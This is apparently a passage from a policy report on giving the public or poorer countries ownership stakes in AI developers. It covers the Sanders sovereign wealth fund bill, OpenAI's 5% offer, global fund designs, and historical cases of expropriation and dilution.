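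The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill as unconstitutional. If the courts upheld it, the fund would benefit, but Congress would have halved every existing owner's share of these companies without compensation. That would set a bad precedent for anyone else with a claim on an American developer.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, recorded no action after the bill's referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, though Sanders could reintroduce it.

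### What each person would receive

Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The Fulcrum estimates that the smaller fund would be worth about $800 billion if Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta matched OpenAI's 5%. The table divides each fund's value among 340 million people.

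| Fund | Value per person, once | Yearly payment at 4% | Yearly payment at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI ($42.6 billion) | $125 | $5 | $6 |
| 5% of six companies ($800 billion) | $2,350 | $94 | $118 |
| The Sanders fund ($7 trillion) | $20,600 | $824 | $1,029 |
| The Sanders fund if its shares lose half their value | $10,300 | $412 | $515 |
| The Sanders fund if its shares grow tenfold | $206,000 | $8,235 | $10,294 |

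If the government received 5% of OpenAI, it could sell the shares and give each American about $125, or keep them and pay each about $6 a year. To pay each American $1,000 a year from that stake, OpenAI would have to be worth $136 trillion, about 160 times its March valuation. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* calls the offer a bad bargain because it either relies on hype or falls far short of covering the damage AI might do. These figures support the second complaint, at least if only OpenAI contributes.

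Paying out more now slows a fund's growth. If the Sanders fund earned 7% a year and paid out 5%, it would grow by about 2% a year. If it paid out 4%, it would grow by about 3%, and after a little over 20 years its yearly payment would be larger than under a 5% payout. If the fund earned only 3%, it would shrink at either payout rate.

The fund would also need cash. Paying out 5% of $7 trillion would take $350 billion a year. Because the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in total dividends to provide it. That is more than the nearly $600 billion of AI investment that the Congressional Research Service expects in the United States in 2026. Developers that are still borrowing and selling shares to build data centres are unlikely to pay so much soon.

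The commission could sell shares instead, and the bill neither requires nor forbids this. If it sold 5% of its holding every year and the companies issued no new shares, its stake would fall from 50% to 30% after ten years. The public would receive money but gradually lose its power to block decisions.

These values are uncertain. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation comes from a private funding round, and the government might get a lower price if it tried to sell $42.6 billion of shares at once. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*, a newsletter for large investors, suggests that a public stake could help validate such valuations. Futurism criticises OpenAI for tying people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. The Congressional Research Service compares the current surge in investment with the railway mania of the 1840s and the dot-com boom, and notes that big technology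 companies make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies.

OpenAI's fund would reduce this risk by also investing in firms that use AI, some of which should gain if competition makes AI cheap. It would also reduce the reward if most of the profits went to a few developers. The Sanders fund would be invested entirely in AI. Sanders's office replies that the government would bear no losses if the shares fell, which is correct in that it would have paid nothing for them. But a family that relied on $1,029 a person would still feel a cut to $515.

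### What protects a fund from its own government

Alaska's voters amended their constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state may invest this money but can't spend it unless voters change the constitution again. According to Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the Alaska fund is worth over $89 billion.

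Alaskans have kept their capital, but the constitution doesn't protect the dividend, so politicians decide each year how much of the income they receive. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend money, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017 because the legislature has to approve dividends like any other spending. The payment fell 60%, from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023, although the fund had not lost nearly that much of its value.

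The dividend may still help protect the fund. Jay Hammond, the governor who helped create it, hoped voters who received a cheque every year would stop politicians from raiding the savings. Bostrom expects rich shareholders to defend an AI company for a similar reason, but a dividend gives people who have no other investments a reason to defend the fund.

Norway relies more on keeping its fund at a distance from domestic politics. Its central bank manages the fund and invests all of it abroad, so ministers can't use it to rescue a Norwegian employer or reward a friendly company. The fund can't own more than 10% of any listed company, and parliament has to approve withdrawals through the national budget. Since 2017 governments have followed a guideline of spending about 3% of the fund a year on average, though it isn't legally binding and the government exceeded it during the pandemic in 2020.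 Trammell and Ho point out that Norway spends the income on public services, while Alaska pays it out in cash.

S. 4825 would protect its fund less than Alaska and Norway protect theirs. The bill only authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year, although Sanders's office presents it as a guarantee that everyone will benefit. Congress would have to approve the money every time, so the dividend would have the same weakness as Alaska's. The capital would be less secure than Alaska's, because an ordinary law would create the fund and another could abolish it. All the shares would also be in American companies that the same government regulates, a situation Norway avoids.

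The commission's independence is doubtful too. No more than four of its seven members could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But the Senate majority leader would supply the candidates for four seats and the Speaker of the House for the other three, so a party that controlled both chambers would choose all the candidates. The limits on removal may not hold either. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed their removal only on the same three grounds.

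The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* considers funds like Norway's and Alaska's worth studying and testing. It suggests that tax rates, contributions and dividend formulas may have to adapt as AI develops. This flexibility is sensible when nobody knows how large the gains will be, but it also makes it easier for officials to cut payments. As in Alaska, a constitution could fix the public's ownership and leave only the yearly payment flexible. An amendment to the US Constitution needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, so this protection would be very hard to obtain and also hard to repeal.

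### When the regulator owns shares

The US government already owns 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, which it acquired in August 2025 for $8.9 billion, using grants that Congress had already funded. The government has no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. By July 2026, according to Axios, Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400%, though other chip companies had also done well. The stake would then have been worth more than $40 billion, about as much as 5% of OpenAI. It belongs to the government and doesn't pay citizens a dividend.

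A government can influence a company without a board seat. About two weeks before the Intel deal, Trump publicly called on Intel's chief executive to resign. Washington has similar power over OpenAI, since the White House was still deciding in July when the company could widely release its most powerful models. Owning shares would give the government another incentive to approve them. If delaying a model reduced OpenAI's value by $50 billion, a 5% stake would lose $2.5 billion and a 50% stake would lose $25 billion.

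One reply is that the government already gains from AI profits through taxes. At the 21% federal corporate rate, it is entitled to $21 of every $100 of profit. Owning 5% of the company would raise its interest to about $25, and owning 50% to about $60, so a 5% stake doesn't change the incentive much. The Sanders fund would change it much more, particularly if voters blamed a safety rule for a smaller cheque. To counter this, his bill makes public safety one of the commission's goals, but financial solvency is another, and the commissioners would have to choose when the two conflicted.

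The same calculation partly supports Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser who wrote "JUST. TAX. THEM." on X, according to Axios. A corporate tax rate of about 25% on these companies would give the government the same income as the 21% rate plus a 5% stake, without making it a part-owner. Shares have an advantage over a tax if a company moves its profits abroad, and they can carry votes. But a passive stake like the one in Intel gives up most of the influence that could make shares the better option.

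A government that owned part of OpenAI but none of its rivals might also favour it, for example by giving it contracts or approving its models faster. Altman's plan for every leading developer to contribute would reduce this risk, as would the Sanders bill, which covers every large AI company. But the bill would also put federal directors on the boards of competing companies. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* warns that this could slow innovation. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate competing companies, but this rule would be hard to enforce if the same commissioners chose directors for all of them and gave every director the same goals.

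Public ownership could also create pressure for a bailout. The Sanders bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing company, but Congress could rescue one with other money. If AI shares crashed and every household lost its payment, demand for a rescue would probably be stronger than it would be today, when fewer people own the shares directly. A rule that the public accepts losses as well as gains could therefore be hard to keep after a crash.

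Investors told Axios that OpenAI's 5% offer looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favour with the administration. Bad motives wouldn't make the shares worthless, and Americans would still own them if a later chief executive regretted the gift. But if OpenAI receives lighter regulation in return, the harm to the public may exceed the value of the shares. Political parties could also compete to promise larger dividends before elections and sell the shares to pay for them.

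### State AI funds outside the United States

Other governments have invested in AI mainly to build up their own industries. The Congressional Research Service describes a British fund of £500 million, or about £7 per person, launched in 2026 to support domestic start-ups and reduce dependence on foreign AI. China has used state-backed venture capital funds for more than a decade, and these investments often give the government a say in companies' decisions. One study found that among Chinese AI firms with both government and private venture funding, 71% got the government's money first. The government may have chosen many of the firms that private investors later supported.

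These funds give their governments some influence over national champions but no claim on the leading AI company, unless one of those champions becomes the leader. Norway's fund comes closer to having such a claim because it buys shares worldwide and owns about 1.5% of the average listed company. If the Sanders bill made Alphabet separate its AI business and the fund held 1.5% of that business, the new shares for Americans would cut the fund's stake to 0.75%.

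## Funds that would hold AI shares for poorer countries

The funds that OpenAI and Sanders have proposed would pay Americans. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone in the world has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing directly to create it. They argue partly from human rights, noting that one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day. They accept that this argument loses force once people have met their basic needs, so it supports a minimum income better than a permanent share. They also argue that inventors build on knowledge humanity accumulated together, which better supports a permanent share. A global fund could turn the moral claim into a legal one by owning shares in AI developers on behalf of poorer countries.

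### How a global fund could work

The fund would first need to get the shares. Developers could donate them, as OpenAI has offered to do for the US government, or a law could make developers hand them over, as the Sanders bill would. The fund could also buy shares with money from donors or a levy. If it paid the market price, poorer countries would gain from the donors' generosity, not the developer's.

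Donors who can't pay everything at once could let the fund borrow against their promises. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) describes how vaccine bonds do this. Governments make legally binding pledges that last 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges. Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poorer countries, gets the money immediately. The UN suggests similar bonds for AI infrastructure and training, but a fund could also use them to buy shares. At 5% interest, pledges of $500 million a year for 20 years would raise about $6.2 billion, enough for 0.6% of a $1 trillion company. If the donors stopped paying, the bondholders would lose money, but the fund would keep its shares unless it had put them up as security.

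The next choice is who legally owns the shares. If each country owned its portion directly, a government short of cash might sell too early, and a corrupt one might keep the money. A trust or foundation could instead own all the shares, with a legal duty to the beneficiaries. Governments could also create an international organisation by treaty to hold them. American law protects the property of recognised international organisations from confiscation, but the president can withdraw that protection.

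A fund with headquarters in Nairobi or Geneva could still have its shares frozen. Most investors in listed American companies don't appear on the company's register. The registered owner is usually a nominee of the Depository Trust Company in New York, which keeps accounts for banks and brokers, and they keep accounts for their customers. A fund in Nairobi might have an account with a Swiss bank, which has an account with an American bank, which has one at the Depository Trust Company. The US government could order either American institution to block the fund's sales and dividends, and the Swiss government could give the Swiss bank a similar order. The fund could avoid these intermediaries by asking the developer to register it directly, but the developer and its register would still be under American law.

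The fund's managers would probably vote the shares, so the countries would need to agree on who appoints the managers. If every country had one vote, small island states could outvote India and Nigeria, but if votes followed population, a few large countries could dominate. The UN's design for a grant-making AI fund puts donors on the steering committee, which is reasonable when they are giving cash. But a developer that donated shares and sat on the committee would help decide how the fund voted on the developer's own business. The fund's votes might matter little anyway at a company like Anthropic, whose founders hold a majority of the general vote.

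A global fund could pay people directly or through their governments. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova points to the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, who pay each member $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from a fund built on casino revenue. Tribal law protects these payments, and a trust holds children's shares until they are adults. A global fund would have no equivalent government to protect its payments. It would also have trouble reaching everyone, because two billion people lack internet access.

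### Most current plans offer aid instead of shares

The best-known official proposal is the UN's Global Fund for AI. UN secretary-general António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (UN News, *Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits all*, 2026). In his speech, published by the United Nations, he said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue.

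The fund would pay for training, data and computing power in the countries with the least AI capacity. The UN's 2025 report suggested starting with $1 billion to $3 billion, mainly from governments and charities. Technology platforms could also voluntarily contribute 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of their transactions. At the higher rate, $1 trillion of transactions would raise $500 million. The fund would give out the money as grants, some tied to performance targets. It isn't designed to own shares in AI developers, so a country would have no claim to more money if those developers became very profitable.

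Other official plans also focus on building AI capacity. The UN report mentions a $60 billion African fund announced in early 2025, but warns that several recent announcements didn't include a source of funding. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme are starting to carry out their AI 10 Billion Initiative in five countries. Such programmes can be useful long before any developer pays a dividend, but they don't make poorer countries part-owners of the leading developers.

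The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes the project's more ambitious original aim, a fund that would belong to all of humanity and pay the poorest people first, gradually raising a worldwide minimum income. The institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, was turning the project into a separate organisation in late 2024. The idea grew out of the Windfall Clause, but Yelizarova, one of the trust's founding researchers, now considers the original clause inadequate because companies can hide, move or reinvest their profits. She suggests acquiring shares as one alternative, but warns that the fund would have to buy early and guess which companies would make the money.

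The Windfall Trust doesn't appear to hold any AI shares yet. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* calls it a "policy accelerator" that helps governments prepare for AI's economic effects. The trust is using its August grant from OpenAI to expand groups that study taxes, welfare and jobs, and to start one on international coordination.

Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* proposes a fund that could pay a basic income worldwide, and its several financing options include shares in AI companies. Another option is a levy of 10% to 15% on a developer's revenue above $1 billion, so a company with revenue of $51 billion would owe $5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The group considers ownership stakes the most powerful option but the most politically contested. It doesn't explain how a global fund would make an American company hand over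 its shares. MacAskill's plan to reserve 10% of a joint AI project for other countries is more specific, but that project doesn't exist.

### How much would 1% pay?

Suppose a fund owned 1% of a company worth $1 trillion. That valuation is realistic, since Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) mentioned three upcoming share offerings by companies worth more. The stake would be worth $10 billion, over three times Guterres's target. If it paid out 4% a year, the fund could distribute $400 million annually. Divided among the world's poorest billion people, that would be 40 cents each per year, or about 13% of one day's income for someone living on $3 a day.

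If each transfer cost 10 cents, fees would take a quarter of this money. If the company paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell shares to make the payments, which would shrink its stake, as could happen to the Sanders fund.

The table shows how large a stake the fund would need to pay a billion people larger amounts, still at 4% a year. The last three columns give the percentage of all the leading developers the fund would have to own if together they were worth $1 trillion, $10 trillion or $100 trillion.

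| Yearly payment per person | Value of the fund | Stake if worth $1 trillion | Stake if worth $10 trillion | Stake if worth $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | $10 billion | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| $10 | $250 billion | 25% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| $100 | $2.5 trillion | Impossible | 25% | 2.5% |
| $1,095 ($3 a day) | $27.4 trillion | Impossible | Impossible | 27% |

A payment of $100 would add about 9% to the income of someone living on $3 a day, which seems a reasonable minimum for a stake that matters. To pay that much, the fund would have to own a quarter of an industry worth $10 trillion, or 2.5% of one worth $100 trillion. A small stake would therefore matter mainly if the industry grew enormously. Before then, the fund could still do some good by concentrating the money. The same $400 million a year would be $40 a person in a country of ten million people, or could pay for the smallest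 version of the UN's AI fund in two and a half years.

### Reserved sites on the seabed

Governments have already tried to reserve part of one new industry, deep-sea mining, for poorer countries. In 1967 the Maltese diplomat Arvid Pardo urged the United Nations to treat the seabed beyond national control as the common heritage of mankind. *Common Heritage of Mankind and the Deep Seabed Area beyond National Jurisdiction*, by Egede and Charles, traces how this idea became a core principle of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The convention created the International Seabed Authority to control mining in that area.

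The International Seabed Authority (2024) explains how it reserves sites. A developed country that wants to explore for nodules, which are lumps of rock rich in metals such as nickel and cobalt, must propose an area large enough for two mines. The applicant divides the area into two parts of equal estimated value and hands over its survey data. The Authority decides which part the applicant gets and keeps the other for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own mining arm. The applicant has no reason to make one part worse, because it might get that part.

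Applicants for two other kinds of mineral deposit found it hard to survey two sites of equal value, so the Authority lets them offer the Enterprise a stake in a future joint venture instead. The stake must be at least 20%, and the Enterprise gets half of it without paying. *Equity Interest Scheme's Compatibility with the UNCLOS 1982's Common Heritage of Mankind* (Merdekawati and Triatmodjo, 2022) notes that the convention never provided for this. Every applicant for one kind of deposit chose the stake, as did three of the four contractors for the other. They did so partly because of surveying costs, but they also avoided giving up a site immediately, and the stake will cost them nothing unless they start mining. AI developers given a choice between handing over shares now and promising them later would probably choose the promise too.

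The original convention required much more of rich countries. Their companies had to sell mining technology to the Enterprise on fair terms, their governments had to help pay for its first mine, and production limits protected countries that mined the same metals on land. The United States and other industrial countries objected, and the 1994 agreement, reprinted in the International Seabed Authority's *Law of the Sea* (2001), removed all three provisions. Under the agreement, a contractor can also apply for the site it gave up if the Enterprise hasn't done so after at least 15 years, but it must offer the Enterprise a partnership. The agreement guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined, but the country has never joined. The Policy Center for the New South's *The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea at Forty* (2024) argues that the compromises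 and a 12-year delay left the promise to developing countries largely unfulfilled.

By 2024 the Authority had allocated 502,411 square kilometres of reserved sites, an area about the size of Spain. The contracts went to companies and agencies sponsored by Tonga, Nauru, Kiribati, the Cook Islands, Jamaica, Singapore and China. Singapore and China, which have little need of the help, together hold 26% of the area. Contractors also have to train people from developing countries. But nobody has received a share of mining profits, because the Authority's members were still negotiating the rules for mining in June 2026, as the International Seabed Authority's *Further Revised Consolidated Text* (2026) shows. The Enterprise still had only an interim head in February.

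A right to a site is worth little without ships, money and expertise, so several countries relied on foreign companies. *Deep Trouble*, a campaigners' report, found that the Canadian company DeepGreen had gained access to reserved sites through local companies sponsored by Nauru, Kiribati and Tonga. The terms were secret, and the report expressed doubt that the three countries would benefit much. DeepGreen later became The Metals Company. In April 2025 its American subsidiary asked the US government for permission to mine in the same region of the Pacific, under an American law that bypasses the Authority.

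A fund that owned AI shares would avoid one of these problems, because a shareholder can collect dividends without knowing how to train a model. Poorer countries that received chips or model weights instead would be in much the same position as Nauru, with an asset they needed a foreign company to use.

### Would anyone defend the fund's shares?

Poorer countries would have few ways to punish a leader that cancelled their shares. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that they could gain influence through regional alliances. Developing countries also asked for a greater role in writing AI rules at the United Nations in September (Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026)), but asking for a role doesn't give them anything to withhold from a leader.

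One reply is that a small stake costs the leader so little that the leader has hardly any reason to cancel it. If a company's other owners cancelled the fund's 1%, they would gain only if this lowered the company's value by less than 1%, and frightening other investors could easily lower it by more. Cancelling a 25% stake would be profitable unless the company lost over 25% of its value. The reply therefore works best for stakes too small to help anyone much, unless the industry grows enormously. In a $100 trillion industry, a 2.5% stake could pay a billion people $100 each, and cancelling it would still lose the other owners money if values fell by more than 2.5%. This favours asking for a small percentage of every leading developer now. The protection would weaken if the developers stopped needing outside investors, or if a government cancelled only the fund's shares and convinced everyone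 else that theirs were safe.

The seabed example partly supports both sides. Rich countries kept the rule on reserved sites, which cost them little, but got rid of their duties to share technology and pay for the Enterprise's first mine. The rule they kept hasn't yet produced any mining income for the countries it was meant to help.

Poorer countries could also collect some money themselves. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing AI services in the country where people use them, whichever country hosts the model. If a billion people each spent $4 a year on AI, a 10% tax would raise 40 cents a person, as much as the 1% stake. Customers might pay much of the tax through higher prices, the poorest would probably spend less than $4, and the leading AI countries might try to block it. But a poorer country could keep collecting the tax even after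 the leader cancelled the country's shares, as long as developers still wanted to sell there.

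## How a valid share can lose its value

A government can cancel a share outright, but it rarely needs to, because it can make the share worthless while leaving the owner with title. Both count as expropriation, the taking of property by a state. A company's own board can do similar damage. The table lists the methods from crudest to subtlest and describes the usual position of a foreigner who owns shares in a Delaware company.

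| Method | Who acts | Legal basis | What the holder can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalisation | Congress | A new law, within the limits of the Fifth Amendment | Sue for compensation |
| Asset freeze | President and Treasury | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Ask for a licence, or sue in courts that usually defer |
| Forced sale | President, advised by CFIUS | Defense Production Act | Demand a fair procedure and keep the sale price |
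| Special tax | Congress | Its power to tax | Very little, because courts rarely treat a tax as a taking |
| Export ban | Commerce Department | Export Control Reform Act | Nothing as a shareholder, though the company can seek a licence |
| New share issue | Board | Company charter and Delaware law | Buy more shares, or sue if the board acted unfairly |
| No dividends | Board | Delaware law | Sell the shares, or try to prove bad faith |
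| Moving the valuable work | Board or controlling owner | Delaware law on conflicts of interest | Sue for a fair price, after finding out |

Governments can also take most of a company's value without taking its shares. Bostrom notes that under the Defense Production Act the president can make a company disclose its capabilities, put government orders first and, in extreme cases, accept controlled prices. Investors might reasonably fear "de facto expropriation". If the government bought all of a developer's output at cost, a fund that owned 10% of the developer would still own 10%, but there would be no profit to share.

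### Nationalisation: the Suez Canal Company

The Suez Canal Company was Egyptian in law but mostly belonged to foreigners. According to *An International Company in Egypt*, French investors originally held 56% of the shares and Egypt's ruler held the other 44%, which the British government later bought. President Nasser nationalised the company on 26 July 1956. He promised to pay shareholders that day's closing price in Paris, according to Macau Daily Times' *This day in history*. Britain and France invaded Egypt that autumn, alongside Israel, but withdrew under American pressure.

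The shareholders settled in April 1958, on terms printed in Hansard (1958), the record of the British parliament. Egypt would pay 28.3 million Egyptian pounds, or about £29 million, and the shareholders would keep the company's assets and debts outside Egypt. They already had 5.3 million of this in tolls that the company had collected in Paris and London since the nationalisation. The other 23 million was due in six yearly instalments without interest, which made it worth only about 20 million at a 5% interest rate.

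The British government's shares alone had been worth about £29 million the day before the nationalisation, according to Hansard (1957). If each of the other shares was worth the same, the whole company was worth about £66 million, so the cash covered less than half of its value. The assets outside Egypt made up some of the difference, and British ministers called the deal "reasonably satisfactory". Hansard (1959) shows that the first instalment arrived on the day it was due.

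Egypt had reasons to compensate the canal's shareholders. Britain had blocked Egyptian accounts in London, and its foreign secretary had described them as security for British claims, according to a peer quoted in Hansard's *Suez Canal Compensation Agreement*. A small country with AI shares probably couldn't block enough American money to have the same effect. The canal's shareholders also had less to lose than AI investors might. Their right to run the canal was due to expire in 1968, so Nasser took 12 years of tolls from them. An AI share has no expiry date, and most of its value may lie decades ahead.

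### Freezing: Russia's central bank reserves

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union and the G7 countries froze about €260 billion belonging to its central bank. About €210 billion of this is in the EU, mostly at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels, according to Xinhua's *Most frozen assets returned to Russia* (2026). (The assets in the headline belong to private investors, who have recovered most of theirs.)

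Russia still owns the reserves but can't spend them, and others receive most of the profit. Euroclear held €202 billion of sanctioned Russian assets and earned €2.3 billion of interest on them in six months, according to its *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026). By then it had paid the EU €6.6 billion of the profits, and another €1.4 billion was due in July. RIA Novosti's *Евроклир на конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских активов* (2026) reports that the assets had reached €204 billion by the end of September.

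Until recently, a single EU government could have ended the freeze on the Russian central bank's reserves, because every member had to agree to renew it every six months. A new mechanism prohibits transfers of the reserves indefinitely, even if the ordinary sanctions lapse (Mayer Brown, 2025). A Moscow court ruled for the central bank in May 2026, but EU law doesn't recognise the judgment. In September the bank challenged an EU regulation that stops it from recovering the money (Sputnik, *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear*, 2026).

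The EU hasn't taken the reserves themselves. It tried and failed to use them for Ukraine in 2025, and the idea returned in August (Euronews, *Once again, the EU grapples with thorny questions on Russian assets*, 2026). In November the EU's ambassador to Ukraine said that including them in talks on the next long-term budget "would make the discussion impossible" (Shandra, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*, 2026). EU leaders then failed to agree on a €45 billion loan to Ukraine at a summit on 27 November and planned to try again in mid-December, with the use of the Russian assets still in dispute (Eyal, *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall*, 2026).

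Owners can take some comfort that Russia has kept title to its frozen assets for more than four years, despite invading a country that the EU supports. But a rival that bought AI shares to keep up with the leader might fall too far behind during a four-year freeze for the money from the shares to help.

### Losing control: Nexperia

The Chinese company Wingtech paid more than 30 billion yuan, about $4.5 billion, for the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia between 2018 and 2020. Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) recounts how Wingtech lost control of it. In September 2025 the Dutch government invoked the Goods Availability Act, citing poor governance and risks to Europe's supply of chips. The next day, according to the law firm CMS, Nexperia board members asked a special chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal to investigate Nexperia. They alleged that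 its chief executive, who also controlled Wingtech, had favoured his other Chinese businesses. The court suspended him and put Nexperia's shares under an administrator.

After China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories and European carmakers ran short of chips, the Dutch government suspended its order in November, but the court's measures stayed in place. In February 2026 the court found valid reasons to doubt how Nexperia had been run and ordered an investigation. The minister's order played no part in that decision, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*. The court also said it had not expropriated anyone, because Wingtech's subsidiary still owns the shares. The subsidiary kept control of one share so that it could attend meetings and receive information, but it lost its majority of the votes.

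Wingtech has since sued in China for 8 billion yuan and the return of its control over Nexperia, and a Chinese court froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related company. On 11 November the Amsterdam court confirmed that the officials it had appointed could look for new investors. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that Wingtech faces fines of up to €300 million if it obstructs them. Wingtech says the officials want to leave it with a minority stake in everything outside China, which it calls "expropriation". The officials deny this and say no one has decided to reduce Wingtech's ownership. Wingtech plans to appeal.

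The court may have had good grounds to act, since a chief executive with a conflict of interest can damage any company. But an American court could have equally good grounds to suspend a foreign owner's votes in an AI developer, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether the court was protecting the company or the country. China's retaliation made the Dutch minister back down, but it didn't restore Wingtech's votes. Wingtech still controls the Chinese factories, so its most useful protection has been property in its own country.

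### Special taxes and export bans

Congress can make a foreigner's shares less valuable by taxing only foreign shareholders, who cannot vote in its elections. The United States normally takes 30% of dividends paid to foreign investors, although many treaties lower the rate and foreign governments are often exempt. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have added up to 20 percentage points for investors from countries whose taxes the United States considered unfair. A fund taxed at the full 50% would have kept $50 of a $100 dividend instead of $70. The proposed tax became leverage in a dispute over how other countries taxed American companies, and Congress dropped it after the other G7 countries agreed to exempt those companies from parts of a global minimum tax.

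Export bans hurt American shareholders too, by reducing the company's sales. But a foreign government may care less about the lost dividends than about losing access to the product. Iran's experience with Eurodif, a uranium enrichment plant in France, shows that owning a share does little to secure supplies.

The shah of Iran lent the Eurodif project $1 billion in 1974. Iran also held an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif through its 40% share of a company that owned 25% of it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, initially had no interest in nuclear power. Eurodif never delivered any fuel to Iran, according to the Arms Control Association. Iran demanded its loan back, and France claimed compensation for orders Iran had cancelled. *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif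 and Others* (2021) reports a French case over whether companies with claims against Iran could seize the repayments.

France began repaying the loan partly because French officials hoped that a settlement would persuade Iran to help free French hostages in Lebanon (The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan*). It made a first payment of $330 million in 1986 (Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986)). By the final settlement in 1991, Iran had received $1.6 billion including interest. American prices had nearly tripled since 1974, so Iran would have needed about $2.8 billion to recover the loan's original purchasing power.

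Iran kept its stake in the French enrichment plant. According to what looks like an official French note, reposted by the website Akhbarboom, the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium, though its French-Iranian company could still receive dividends. Iran had cancelled its own orders first, so France didn't simply cheat it. When Iran later wanted nuclear fuel, its stake didn't entitle it to any. A country that buys AI shares to secure access to the best models would also need a separate supply contract, and an export ban could override that contract.

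### Dilution, dividends and a second company

A board can shrink a shareholder's claim by issuing new shares, without any government action. Suppose a fund owns 10% of a developer, which then sells new shares to other investors in four funding rounds, with each round's new shares making up 10% of the enlarged company. Each round cuts the fund's stake by a tenth, to 9%, 8.1%, 7.3% and finally 6.6% (10% × 0.9⁴).

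When the company sells new shares at a fair price, the fund loses influence but no money. If the company is worth $900 billion and sells $100 billion of new shares, it is then worth $1 trillion. The fund's stake falls from 10% to 9% but is still worth $90 billion. If the board instead gives the new shares to insiders for nothing, the company is still worth $900 billion and the fund's stake falls to $81 billion. Four such gifts, each cutting the fund's percentage by a tenth, would reduce its stake to $59 billion. Even fair sales can remove a right that depends on the size of the stake. If the fund needed 7.5% to appoint a director, it would lose that right after three sales that each cut its percentage by a tenth.

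In Delaware, shareholders have no automatic right to buy newly issued shares, so the fund would have to get one written into the charter or a contract. It would then have to spend $10 billion in every $100 billion funding round to keep its 10% stake. A poorer country that received its shares as a gift probably couldn't afford that. It would be safer with a right to free additional shares, like the one in the Sanders bill.

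Withholding dividends is simpler still, because the board decides whether to pay them. In 1919 Michigan's supreme court ordered Ford Motor Company to pay its shareholders about $19 million after Henry Ford stopped special dividends to expand the business and cut the price of cars. Courts rarely order such payments. They usually accept that a growing company has good uses for its cash, as an AI developer often would. A fund that can't sell its shares could wait decades for its first payment.

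The subtlest way to reduce a share's value is to move the profitable work to another company. Suppose the fund owns 10% of a developer whose best model earns $100 billion a year. The founders set up a second company, which they own entirely, and it pays the developer $5 billion a year to license the model. The fund's portion of the profit falls from $10 billion to $500 million, even though it still owns 10% of the developer. Delaware courts can make controlling owners prove that such a deal is fair, but in March 2025 the state made these deals easier to defend. To challenge the deal, the fund would also have to know about the model and estimate its value, which is difficult if only the founders' engineers have used it.

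A developer could also keep its best model for internal use without breaking any rule. Shareholders might eventually profit if the model designed better chips for the developer. But if it mainly gave the founders political influence, or the host state better weapons, the gain would never appear in the accounts, and a 10% share of the profit would exclude most of the value the company had produced.

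### When investors stop being needed

In his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*, the economist Raymond Vernon described why promises to investors tend to weaken. A country that wants a copper mine offers a foreign company low taxes, because the company can still go elsewhere. Once the company has spent $1 billion on shafts and railways, it can't move them. The government can then raise taxes until the company is barely better off staying, and by then the government may have learned enough to run the mine itself. Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain".

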